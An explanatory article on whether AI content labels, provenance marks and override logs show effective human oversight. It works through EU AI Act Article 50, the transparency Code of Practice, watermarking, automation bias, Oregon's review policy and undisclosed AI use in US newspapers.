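# AI content labels and override logs as evidence of human oversight

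## Oversight of one decision at a time

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations that use AI often offer AI labels or override logs as proof that this happens. An AI label is a visible or audible notice that AI generated or altered a piece of content. An override log records what an AI system recommended in each case, what a person then decided, when and why. Each label or log entry covers a single item, such as one letter or one decision, but organisations usually present them as evidence that people oversee everything they do with the system.

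*Humanwashing* (2026) describes the promise of a "human in the loop" as one of AI developers' most popular replies to sceptics, and argues that too few people have examined what human oversight means. The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight, and its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems.

### A benefit claim and a letter

Suppose someone applies for help with the rent at a council benefits office that uses AI. An AI system compares the application with other records and recommends that the caseworker, who will decide the case, refuse it because the claimant earns too much. The caseworker opens the file, sees that the earnings came from a job that ended in March, and awards the benefit. Another AI tool drafts the letter, and the caseworker sends it.

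The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who can accept, change or reject the recommendation. The decision is an override because it differs from the recommendation. Under the AI Act, the company that developed the system and put it on the market is the provider, and the council, which uses the system in its work, is the deployer.

The claimant would learn from a label at the foot of the letter that AI helped to write it, but not who decided the claim, that a system had recommended refusal, or whether anyone read the letter before it went out. The override entry in the case file would record the recommendation (refuse), the decision (award), the caseworker's name, the time and a reason, but nothing about the letter. If the caseworker had agreed with the system, the entry might have been a single line, "refuse, refuse", and it would look the same whether the caseworker had thought for ten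 minutes or just clicked once.

The letter is close to everyday practice in Britain. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, reviewed 101 case studies and spoke to 35 people from 22 organisations. The most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation, and the report lists drafting among the tasks councils should start with because their value is clearest. AI recommendations on claims are less typical there. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted a sample of 11 councils about algorithms in the welfare system. According to UKAuthority's *ICO allays fears over algorithms in benefits claims*, it found simple algorithms that reduced administrative work, and understood that there was "meaningful human involvement" before any final decision on entitlement. American agencies have gone further. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025),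 in *Rethinking the Loop*, describe systems that help determine how many hours of home care or how much income support a person receives.

### Meaningful and effective

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as an arrangement in which at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS adds that this person has proper training and enough authority to override the system.

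On this account, oversight is "meaningful" when the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality or symbolic gesture. It is "effective" when the involvement tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm and promoting fairness. In the benefits office, "meaningful" concerns whether the caseworker really works on the claim and is in a position to reach a different answer, while "effective" concerns whether fewer claimants lose money they are entitled to. A conscientious caseworker could study every file and still make as many mistakes as the system does.

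The line between the two is blurrier than that example suggests, because the EDPS writes better decisions into both definitions. Others do not draw it at all. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the words as synonyms. Nor does everyone look for effectiveness in the same place. For Sterz and colleagues it depends on the person overseeing the system, who must have

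- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
- self-control, the capacity to choose a course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, which include wanting to reduce the risk.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead call oversight effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. An inspector could partly check the four conditions by visiting the office and interviewing staff, but would need data on what happened to claimants to check whether oversight had reduced harm. Whether a person's involvement was "meaningful" is also a legal test in data protection law, with its own criteria.

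### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees the recommendation before forming a view may lean on it too heavily. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, which describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a caseworker who reads "refuse" might never look for the date the job ended.

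The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also note that the explicit duty falls on providers, although deployers largely control tiredness, workload, training and accountability for the outcome, which all affect the bias.

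A caseworker should accept a machine's recommendation when it is right, so agreement alone does not show bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will therefore rarely be enough to prove that automation bias occurred. Proving it usually requires many decisions and knowledge of the correct answers. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. If a caseworker overrides recommendations out of dislike for the system, the log will make them look vigilant.

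The strength of automation bias seems to depend on the reviewer and the task. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected. However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and all four of the latter tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. A caseworker has better reasons to check the AI's suggestions than an online worker does, but may also be under pressure to get through a queue of claims.

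### One decision or the whole system

Everything so far concerns a person looking at one case. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, in which someone can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. They also describe two other layers. In systemic oversight, people watch the system's behaviour over many cases and recalibrate, retrain or redesign it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties.

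Some faults are visible only across many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised threshold, though whether the process was unfair is a matter of judgement. A reviewer who read the 20 applications one at a time might find nothing odd in any of them. It would be just as hard to tell from a single file that a benefits system refused one group of claimants slightly too often.

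Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban conclude that deciding whether to keep or change each output is too narrow a form of oversight for public benefits, and that people, including benefit recipients, should have a say throughout the system's life, starting with whether to adopt it. The argument for reviewing single decisions is that a person can still act before the output takes effect, which is why the EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight. Retraining the model next month may spare future claimants, but it comes too late for a current claimant who needs the money for rent.

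*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a "gate", a person whose contribution the process needs to reach a decision, from a "switch", a person who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. If no claim leaves the office without the caseworker's signature, the caseworker is a gate. In Baum and Laux's account, overseeing is the switch's role, and clicking "approve" on every case without real judgement does not make someone an overseer. One person can hold both roles, but they are then checking a process they are part of. Baum and Laux therefore suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across cases, and that person would need more than individual log entries.

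### Two senses of "measure"

Discussions of oversight use "measure" to mean either a step intended to improve matters or a quantity. A council takes the first kind of measure when it makes a caseworker sign every refusal. The error catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers override, is the second kind, and the council can use it to tell how well the signing requirement works.

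*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how likely people were to follow an AI system's wrong advice on easy identification tasks. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets at the US Military Academy and 18.2% for members of the public.

Labelling letters and logging overrides are steps in a process, and counting how often they happen does not measure how many errors they prevent. If the council reports that every refusal carries a signature, nobody yet knows how many wrong refusals the signatures prevented. An override log, unlike a label, can provide part of the data for an error catch rate, provided that someone independently establishes which recommendations were wrong.

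### From a record to effective oversight

To get from a label or a log entry to effective oversight, one has to accept five claims:

1. The record is accurate.
2. A person was involved.
3. That person could have changed the result.
4. That person examined the case.
5. The result was better for it.

Each claim needs evidence beyond whatever supports the claims before it.

AI labels and override logs may be inaccurate. A letter template may print the AI notice on every letter, including those a caseworker wrote from scratch, and logging software may fill in the "reviewed by" field with the name of whoever is logged in, whether or not that person reviewed the decision. To detect such errors, someone has to compare the record with another source, such as the drafting tool's history.

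An accurate label shows that AI was involved in producing the letter, but it isn't evidence that a person was involved unless it also covers human review. A log entry under the caseworker's name is better evidence of human involvement, though Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision.

People are often involved in automated decisions without having real power over them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options"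 for cases where a person only seems able to influence a system.

On this point, an override entry is much stronger evidence than an entry recording agreement. If the award in the example took effect, the caseworker evidently could change that result. A file full of acceptances could equally come from reviewers who agree with the system or from reviewers whose manager has forbidden them to disagree. Telling these two cases apart requires evidence about the office, such as written instructions, software permissions, and what happened to the last person who overrode the system.

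A reviewer may have the power to override a decision and still not review it properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and, according to the EDPS, could in theory override them. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

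Time stamps can help here, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could search them for signs of inattention. Approval eight seconds after opening a long file is suspicious, but a ten-minute gap doesn't show that the caseworker read the file, because they may have been interrupted. The stated reason can be stronger evidence. To write "Earnings from a job that ended in March", the caseworker had to find that fact in the file, whereas they could tick a box marked "reviewed" without reading it.

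The claim that the result was better is the hardest to support, because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in American child protection, in which some workers allocating investigations received real-time support from an algorithm. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the workers did not follow the predictions mechanically. This is the right kind of outcome evidence, but the trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, so it measured the effect of adding the algorithm rather than the workers' contribution. Grimon and Mills examined that contribution through counterfactual exercises, in which workers and the algorithm together outperformed automation alone.

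Human review can also fail to improve a decision. The EDPS cites field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. In the benefits office, the override improved the result only if the job had ended and the claimant met the other conditions. Someone other than the caseworker would have to decide the claim again to confirm that.

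## What an AI label states

Suppose the line at the foot of the claimant's letter reads "Produced with the help of AI". The claimant could take any of four claims from it:

1. Someone used AI to produce the letter.
2. AI wrote most of it.
3. No person checked it.
4. The letter is false or misleading.

An accurate label shows that someone used AI. Depending on the wording, it may also show that AI did most of the work. It is not evidence that nobody read a labeled letter before it was sent, or that the decision in the letter is wrong.

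### Amount, checking and truth

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) provides three icons that anyone may use. "AI generated" is for content that AI made entirely, "AI modified" is for content that AI changed in part, and a plain "AI" icon doesn't specify how much AI contributed. A reader can conclude that AI made most of the content only from the "AI generated" icon. "AI modified" could refer to a swapped face or a single rewritten paragraph, and the phrase "produced with the help of AI" could cover almost any amount of AI use.

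Content can carry an AI label even if a person has reviewed it. In the EU, a label on text is some evidence that nobody did, because a publisher need not label an AI-written article that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. However, publishers can label reviewed articles anyway, and deepfakes have no such exemption. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An AI-generated video of a mayor therefore needs a label even if three editors have approved it frame by frame.

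Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label is meant to inform people of the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish authenticity (whether content is what it purports to be) from truthfulness (whether it is factually correct). One of their examples of a deepfake is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. Even if the results are correct, the video needs a label because the chief executive never gave the speech.

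The guidelines also say that a label should not affect the decision on whether content is illegal. For example, a labelled deepfake can still infringe a trademark.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

An AI label is a process label, meaning that it describes how the content was made. A harm label, such as "misleading" or "altered to deceive", describes how the content may harm someone who believes it. Checking a process label requires the file's history, while checking a harm label requires knowing what the content conveys, whether that is true, and who is likely to see it.

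Content can easily fit a harm label or an AI label without fitting both. If someone uses ordinary editing software to slow down a video of a politician so that the politician seems drunk, a harm label would fit, but an AI label would be false. If a weather service publishes an accurate storm warning that AI wrote, only the AI label would fit.

Under EU law, whether a picture counts as a deepfake depends partly on whether it could mislead people, but the label required for deepfakes mentions only AI. The law therefore doesn't require this label on every AI-made picture or on every misleading one. One of the Commission's examples of content that is not a deepfake is an entirely AI-generated advertisement in which mice argue about cheese. It needs no visible label because nobody would take it for real.

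The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, describes a marking that is somewhat closer to a harm label. According to the Commission, the Act lists prominent markings on deceptively realistic images, audio and video among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks, however the content was made. The slowed-down video could qualify for such a marking, but the marking would not establish that the video had hurt anyone.

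### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose the council is in an EU country and its press officer uses an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a family receiving the keys to a flat. The officer uses the picture in a Facebook post about new social housing. Viewers will see an accurate label only if several steps succeed.

The generator first attaches a record to the file. The usual format is C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) describes C2PA as the most widespread standard of its kind. The record might contain the generator's name, the time, and a statement that AI made the picture. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the hash and the record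 with the provider's secret key. Other software can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this record, and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. The record may still be false, because a thief who obtains the key can sign anything and a badly written program can sign a false statement. The signature also does not prove that the scene took place. If someone uses a camera that signs its photographs to photograph a screen showing the AI picture, the result will be a validly signed photograph of a family that does not exist. The signature will not identify the press officer either. The European Commission states that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

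Signed metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and a website may discard metadata when it processes an upload.

For this reason the generator also adds a watermark, a pattern of changes to the pixels that is too slight for people to see. Infostart reports that detectors can still find watermarks such as Google DeepMind's SynthID after someone has cropped, resized, compressed or taken a screenshot of the picture. But watermarks can be destroyed, and Bontcheva and colleagues want providers to test theirs against people who try to remove them, regenerate the content without them, or copy them. A watermark copied onto a genuine photograph could make it look like the work of AI.

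To watermark text, a language model uses a secret key at each step to favour some words over others that would do equally well. Suppose the key favours half of the options. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, so chance is a poor explanation. In a 20-word text, the same proportion would be 13, and chance alone produces 13 or more about one time in eight, so short texts are hard to watermark. According to Infostart, the watermark also effectively disappears if someone rewords the text or has it translated into another language and back.

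Someone then has to look for the marks. Any software can read signed metadata that follows an open standard, but a watermark generally requires its own detector. Bontcheva and colleagues give providers that sign the Code until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a publicly readable "signpost" in the file that shows which detector to use. Otherwise, a person with a picture of unknown origin may have to try one detector after another. A negative result means only that the detector did not find the mark it was looking for.

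Detectors can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures would flag 1,000 of every million ordinary photographs. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the detectors are because, as Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet and providers will initially rely on their own tests.

Finally, someone has to turn the result into a label that viewers can see. Facebook's owner, Meta, adds an "AI Info" label when it detects industry-standard signals or users disclose that they used AI (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). If the upload has lost its marks and the press officer discloses nothing, viewers will see what looks like an ordinary photograph. A label that exists only in Facebook's interface can also disappear when someone downloads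 the picture and posts it elsewhere. The Code therefore asks deployers to embed the label in the content or use an overlay that looks like part of it.

Most of these failures remove a label that should be there, and only a few, such as a copied watermark or a false alarm, add one wrongly. A label is therefore fairly good evidence that someone used AI, but a missing label is poor evidence that nobody did.

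### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

The EU's rules on all this are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which divides the work between providers and deployers.

- Under paragraph 2, providers must mark AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible.
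- Under paragraph 4, deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated two kinds of content: deepfakes, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, they may disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.
- Under paragraph 5, people must receive this information clearly and distinguishably, at the latest when they first encounter the content.

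Marking and labelling are separate duties. In the housing example, the company behind the image generator has to mark the picture, and the council has to label it if viewers could take it for a photograph of real tenants. According to the European Commission, the council cannot rely on the company's mark, because viewers cannot see it. Facebook is not a deployer if it only hosts the post, and the Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve marks. Paragraph 4 is not a general rule to label all AI content, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

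The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives instructions for meeting these duties. Providers that sign it commit to marking most content with at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and a watermark. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that if one mark fails, another may survive. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs no watermark because current techniques do not work reliably on text that short.

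Providers must also offer a detection tool, in most cases free of charge, and must show whether its results are based on metadata, a watermark or something else. They may limit the detector for free-form text to verified experts such as regulators, researchers and journalists, since its results could mislead the public. Deployers can use the EU icons or design an equivalent label with the letters "AI" as its main element. Hamit reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

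Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July that the Code adequately covers paragraphs 2, 4 and 5, and that the European AI Board endorsed the assessment the next day. But Mondaq quotes the opinion's caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and authorities can still examine what a signatory does, so an organisation's signature does not prove that its labels are accurate.

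The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until all language versions were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers them in more than 20 languages.

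Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output. Dagens PS's *2 december* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot among these systems. Deployers had no grace period for labels. They don't have to go back and label deepfakes made before August, but a public-interest text that a council generated in July and published in September needs a label unless the exemption for reviewed text applies. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for violations, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

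The law that created the December deadline also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the human oversight requirement in Article 14. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An organisation in the EU can therefore have a duty to label AI content before the Act requires it to have people oversee its high-risk systems.

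### China and California

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and metadata marks, and they give online platforms a much larger role than the EU does. A platform must check uploads for marks and apply one of three labels. If the metadata contains a mark, the label presents the content as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the label presents it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI generation, the label presents the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Unlike the EU icons, these labels give viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is.

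California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025, moving the start date to 2 August 2026. It covers providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, provide a free detection tool, and give users the option of adding a visible label. The Act does not cover text. The amendments also require large platforms, from 2027, to let users see the origin data in files. The press officer's picture would need a visible label in China and probably in the EU, but under the Californian Act the officer could choose whether to add one.

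### Hard cases

The definition of an AI label leaves unclear how much alteration by AI counts. EU law sets different standards for marking and for labelling.

| Case | Must the provider mark it? | Must the deployer label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with brighter colours and no red-eye | No | No |
| Photograph with a person removed, which changes its meaning | Yes | Yes, if it would pass as authentic |
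| Human text with AI-corrected grammar | No | Probably not |
| Human text that AI restructured and rewrote | Yes | Only if published on a matter of public interest without human review |
| Speech in written AI translation | No | Only if published on a matter of public interest without human review |
| Speech dubbed in the speaker's cloned voice | Yes | Yes |
| The caseworker's AI-drafted letter | Yes, unless it is very short | No |

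How the retouched photograph is treated depends on whether the edit changes its meaning. The European Commission counts sharpening, blurring faces and colouring a black-and-white picture as standard editing, which needs no mark. Removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor to create a deepfake. Removing a protester from a news photograph of a minister's visit is technically the same operation, but it changes what viewers understand about the visit. Software cannot determine this from the pixels alone, so providers and deployers will have to judge, and they will sometimes disagree.

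Text polished by AI raises a similar problem. Grammar corrections and small improvements to style do not require marking, but rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning does. Many people ask a chatbot to "make this sound better" and get something in between. The law also includes the exception for standard editing in paragraph 2 but not in paragraph 4. The exception therefore does not expressly rule out treating a newspaper column as "manipulated" because AI made minor changes to its punctuation, though that would be an odd result.

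The provider's duty to mark and the duty to label differ most clearly for the translated speech. The Commission lists AI translations of text among the alterations that need no mark. But it also says that an AI translation of an article needs no label if a human has reviewed it. This implies that an unreviewed translation, published to inform the public about a political speech, would need a label but no mark. If AI instead dubs the speech in the politician's own voice, the result needs both a mark and a label, however faithful the translation, because the politician never spoke those words in that language.

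The caseworker's letter is the reverse of the written translation. The provider of the drafting tool must mark the text because AI generated it, and if the tool exports a Word document or a PDF, the Code says the file should carry both signed metadata and a watermark. When the council prints and posts the letter, the metadata stays on the council's computer. The claimant could scan the letter to check for the watermark, but might not have access to the detector, and a 100-word letter would probably be too short to contain a watermark.

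Article 50 does not require the council to label the letter. The labelling duty covers only published text, and the Commission excludes private correspondence, including letters written for professional purposes. The line at the foot of the letter is therefore voluntary, and a claimant whose letter has no such line cannot conclude that a person wrote it. The system's recommendation to refuse the claim matters far more to the claimant than the drafting of the letter, but the rules require neither a mark nor a label for it. The recommendation is a single word on the caseworker's screen, and the Commission excludes outputs that short from the marking duty.

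## When human review removes the duty to label

Suppose the council, again in an EU country, uses AI to draft an article about a change to its rent support scheme and publishes it on its website. The article informs the public about a public service, so Article 50(4) of the AI Act normally requires a label. The exemption for reviewed text lets the council leave the label off if someone has reviewed the article or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

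This exemption ties labels directly to oversight, because it treats human review as a substitute for telling readers about the AI. A reader who finds no label on the article might therefore hope that somebody checked it. But there are at least four possible explanations:

1. AI wrote the article and someone reviewed it.
2. AI wrote the article, but the rule does not cover it.
3. The council wrote the article without AI.
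4. AI wrote the article, nobody reviewed it, and the council broke the rule.

The web page looks the same in all four cases. Readers can't easily rule out the second because the boundaries of the rule are unclear. According to the European Commission, the rule covers an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and corporate reports with investor information on a listed company's website. The Commission says it doesn't cover a fantasy novel, ordinary advertising copy, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

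A reader who had access to a watermark detector could rule out the third explanation by finding the drafting tool's mark, but could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the text. The name of the responsible editor doesn't help much either. The Commission wants that person's or organisation's identity and contact details to be easy to find, but allows them to appear in a website's terms and conditions, where they would be the same for every article. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities, but readers have little evidence on which to base a suspicion.

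### What counts as review

Under the Commission's guidelines, human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that control in practice. A spell-check, an automated review, a cursory approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. In one of the Commission's examples, AI-generated articles still need a label when a second AI system edits them and a human editor only gives them a superficial grammar check.

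The exemption also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off. Suppose a benefits officer checks the rent article against the scheme's rules on Monday, and on Tuesday the press officer asks a chatbot to rewrite it in half the length. The exemption no longer covers the article, though presumably someone could restore it by reviewing the shorter version.

The guidelines do not specify how many of the facts a reviewer has to check, or against what. They also do not require the reviewer to know that AI wrote the text. If a guest author secretly uses a chatbot and the newspaper's editor checks the piece as thoroughly as any other, it seems to qualify for the exemption.

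### What a publisher has to record

The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues asks for much less evidence than that definition might suggest. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. The Code asks all other signatories for a policy that includes at least the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the staff and procedures for review. Signatories need not document individual reviews, including what the reviewer did or what the AI contributed.

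The second draft of the Code, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, also called for "minimal documentation" showing that the texts had undergone review or editorial control. The final version kept the two elements but dropped the call for documentation.

An inspector who asks about the rent article may therefore receive a policy, a list of staff and an editor's telephone number. These show that the council could have reviewed the article, but not that anyone did. If nobody reviewed it, the council has broken the law even if its paperwork is perfect, but the inspector would need other evidence to prove this, such as the document's editing history or an interview with the editor. An override log has an entry for each decision, even if the entry is uninformative, whereas the Code does not require the council to keep a record of its review of this unlabelled article.

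One good reason to ask newspapers for few records is that a record of who checked which claim with whom could expose confidential sources if a regulator demanded it. The Code also says that its commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources. This argument is much weaker for exempting a council or a listed company, which could record the reviewer, the date and the approved version of each text without endangering anyone.

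By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the Code's section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi and Lrytas. Organisations that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information about their labelling.

### Oregon's rules for state agencies

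The US state of Oregon published its own rules on human review on 16 June 2026, six days after the Code appeared. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) covers generative AI and "agentic" AI, which pursues goals with limited human intervention, in most of the state's executive branch.

Under a companion document, the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), AI output counts as reviewed when a responsible person confirms that it is factually correct and appropriate for use, and that they are willing to stand behind it. The reviewer should honestly be able to say "If this is wrong, it's on me" before releasing it.

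Agencies must set out what people have to review, who may review it and who gives final approval. They need to log individual reviews only if they consider it appropriate, and need a process for checking the log only if they consider that necessary. An existing step, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, is often enough. It usually records a name and a time for each item, which is more than the Code requires, but neither this record nor a one-line log entry shows how carefully anyone checked.

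How closely the reviewer must look depends on the risk. In the example for low-risk internal uses, the reviewer scans the output and verifies facts that would do harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. For repetitive work, such as using AI to read scanned documents, checking a sample may be enough, so most items go unreviewed. Higher-risk uses need more detailed requirements and specific safeguards.

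Oregon's policy requires both review and disclosure, and its main difference from the EU rule is that review does not remove the duty to disclose. For systems with a public audience, the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) also calls for a two- to three-page online description of where people are involved and how to appeal or correct a result. The public can learn from this description how the system is supposed to work, but not whether anyone read a particular letter.

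If the benefits office were an Oregon state agency, the policy would cover the AI-drafted letter to the claimant, because it applies to agency business in general and not only to published text. But it might not cover the system that recommended refusing the claim, because it excludes systems that use only data analytics, statistical modelling or machine learning, as many systems that score or sort claims do.

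### AI in American newspapers

Newspapers have editors, so they should find it easier than most publishers to meet the exemption's conditions. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how newspapers use AI. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector, to classify each article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

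Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic. The rate was also much higher in other languages (31%) than in English (8%). In a separate comparison at the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles from the same summer.

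Russell and colleagues include employees of Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, so its accuracy needs independent support. They cite an outside evaluation that found a false positive rate of 0.08%. They also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. At that rate of about 0.1%, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98% of a sample of articles marked as human and 78% of those marked as AI. So the overall figure of 9% is probably about right. Any single flag could still be wrong, and a "mixed" result does not show what the AI did.

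The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed AI under conditions and two prohibited it.

An article is exempt from the EU rule if an editor reviewed it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. A detector can't show whether an editor reviewed an article, so we don't know how many of the 193 articles, out of 200, would break the rule today. Almost all of them might comply, or almost none. To find out, someone would have to ask the newspapers, and under the Code they would not need to have a record of the answer.

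More recent cases suggest that editors disagree about what they owe their readers. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* added a disclaimer to a Harvard professor's opinion piece because he had used AI in a way that broke its guidelines (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). Less than two weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* defended an op-ed that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI without disclosing it, on the grounds that it was his "genuine opinion". The news-industry site Nieman Lab then contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written op-ed (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). Editors can only enforce a rule against such pieces if they can recognise them, which is still difficult.

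### Is the exemption justified?

There are three plausible arguments for the exemption, but each has a serious problem. The first is that review catches the errors that make AI text risky. The second is that editorial responsibility gives publishers a reason to review properly. The third is that a label on a reviewed text would mislead readers into thinking nobody had checked it.

Review catches some errors. An editor who checks an AI-written article about a council meeting against the minutes will notice an invented vote. But Tobitt's list of AI mistakes in journalism includes many that got past professional editors. The *New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist, and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice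 didn't match the author's. The list cannot show how often review fails, because it leaves out most of the errors that editors caught.

Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 it had classified as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the articles classified as AI-generated and 5% of the others. They conclude that human revision often leaves AI errors uncorrected. That goes a little too far, since nobody knows how many of the 41 articles a person had reviewed. Either editors reviewed most of them and review works badly, or they reviewed few and the newspapers were publishing unchecked AI text without saying so. Both possibilities are bad for a reader who relies on a missing label.

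Review also takes time. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories* that the business news site gets most of its content from one AI-assisted reporter, who publishes more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to produce and fact-check each story. Unless other people do the checking, it is hard to see how every story could get the kind of review the Commission describes.

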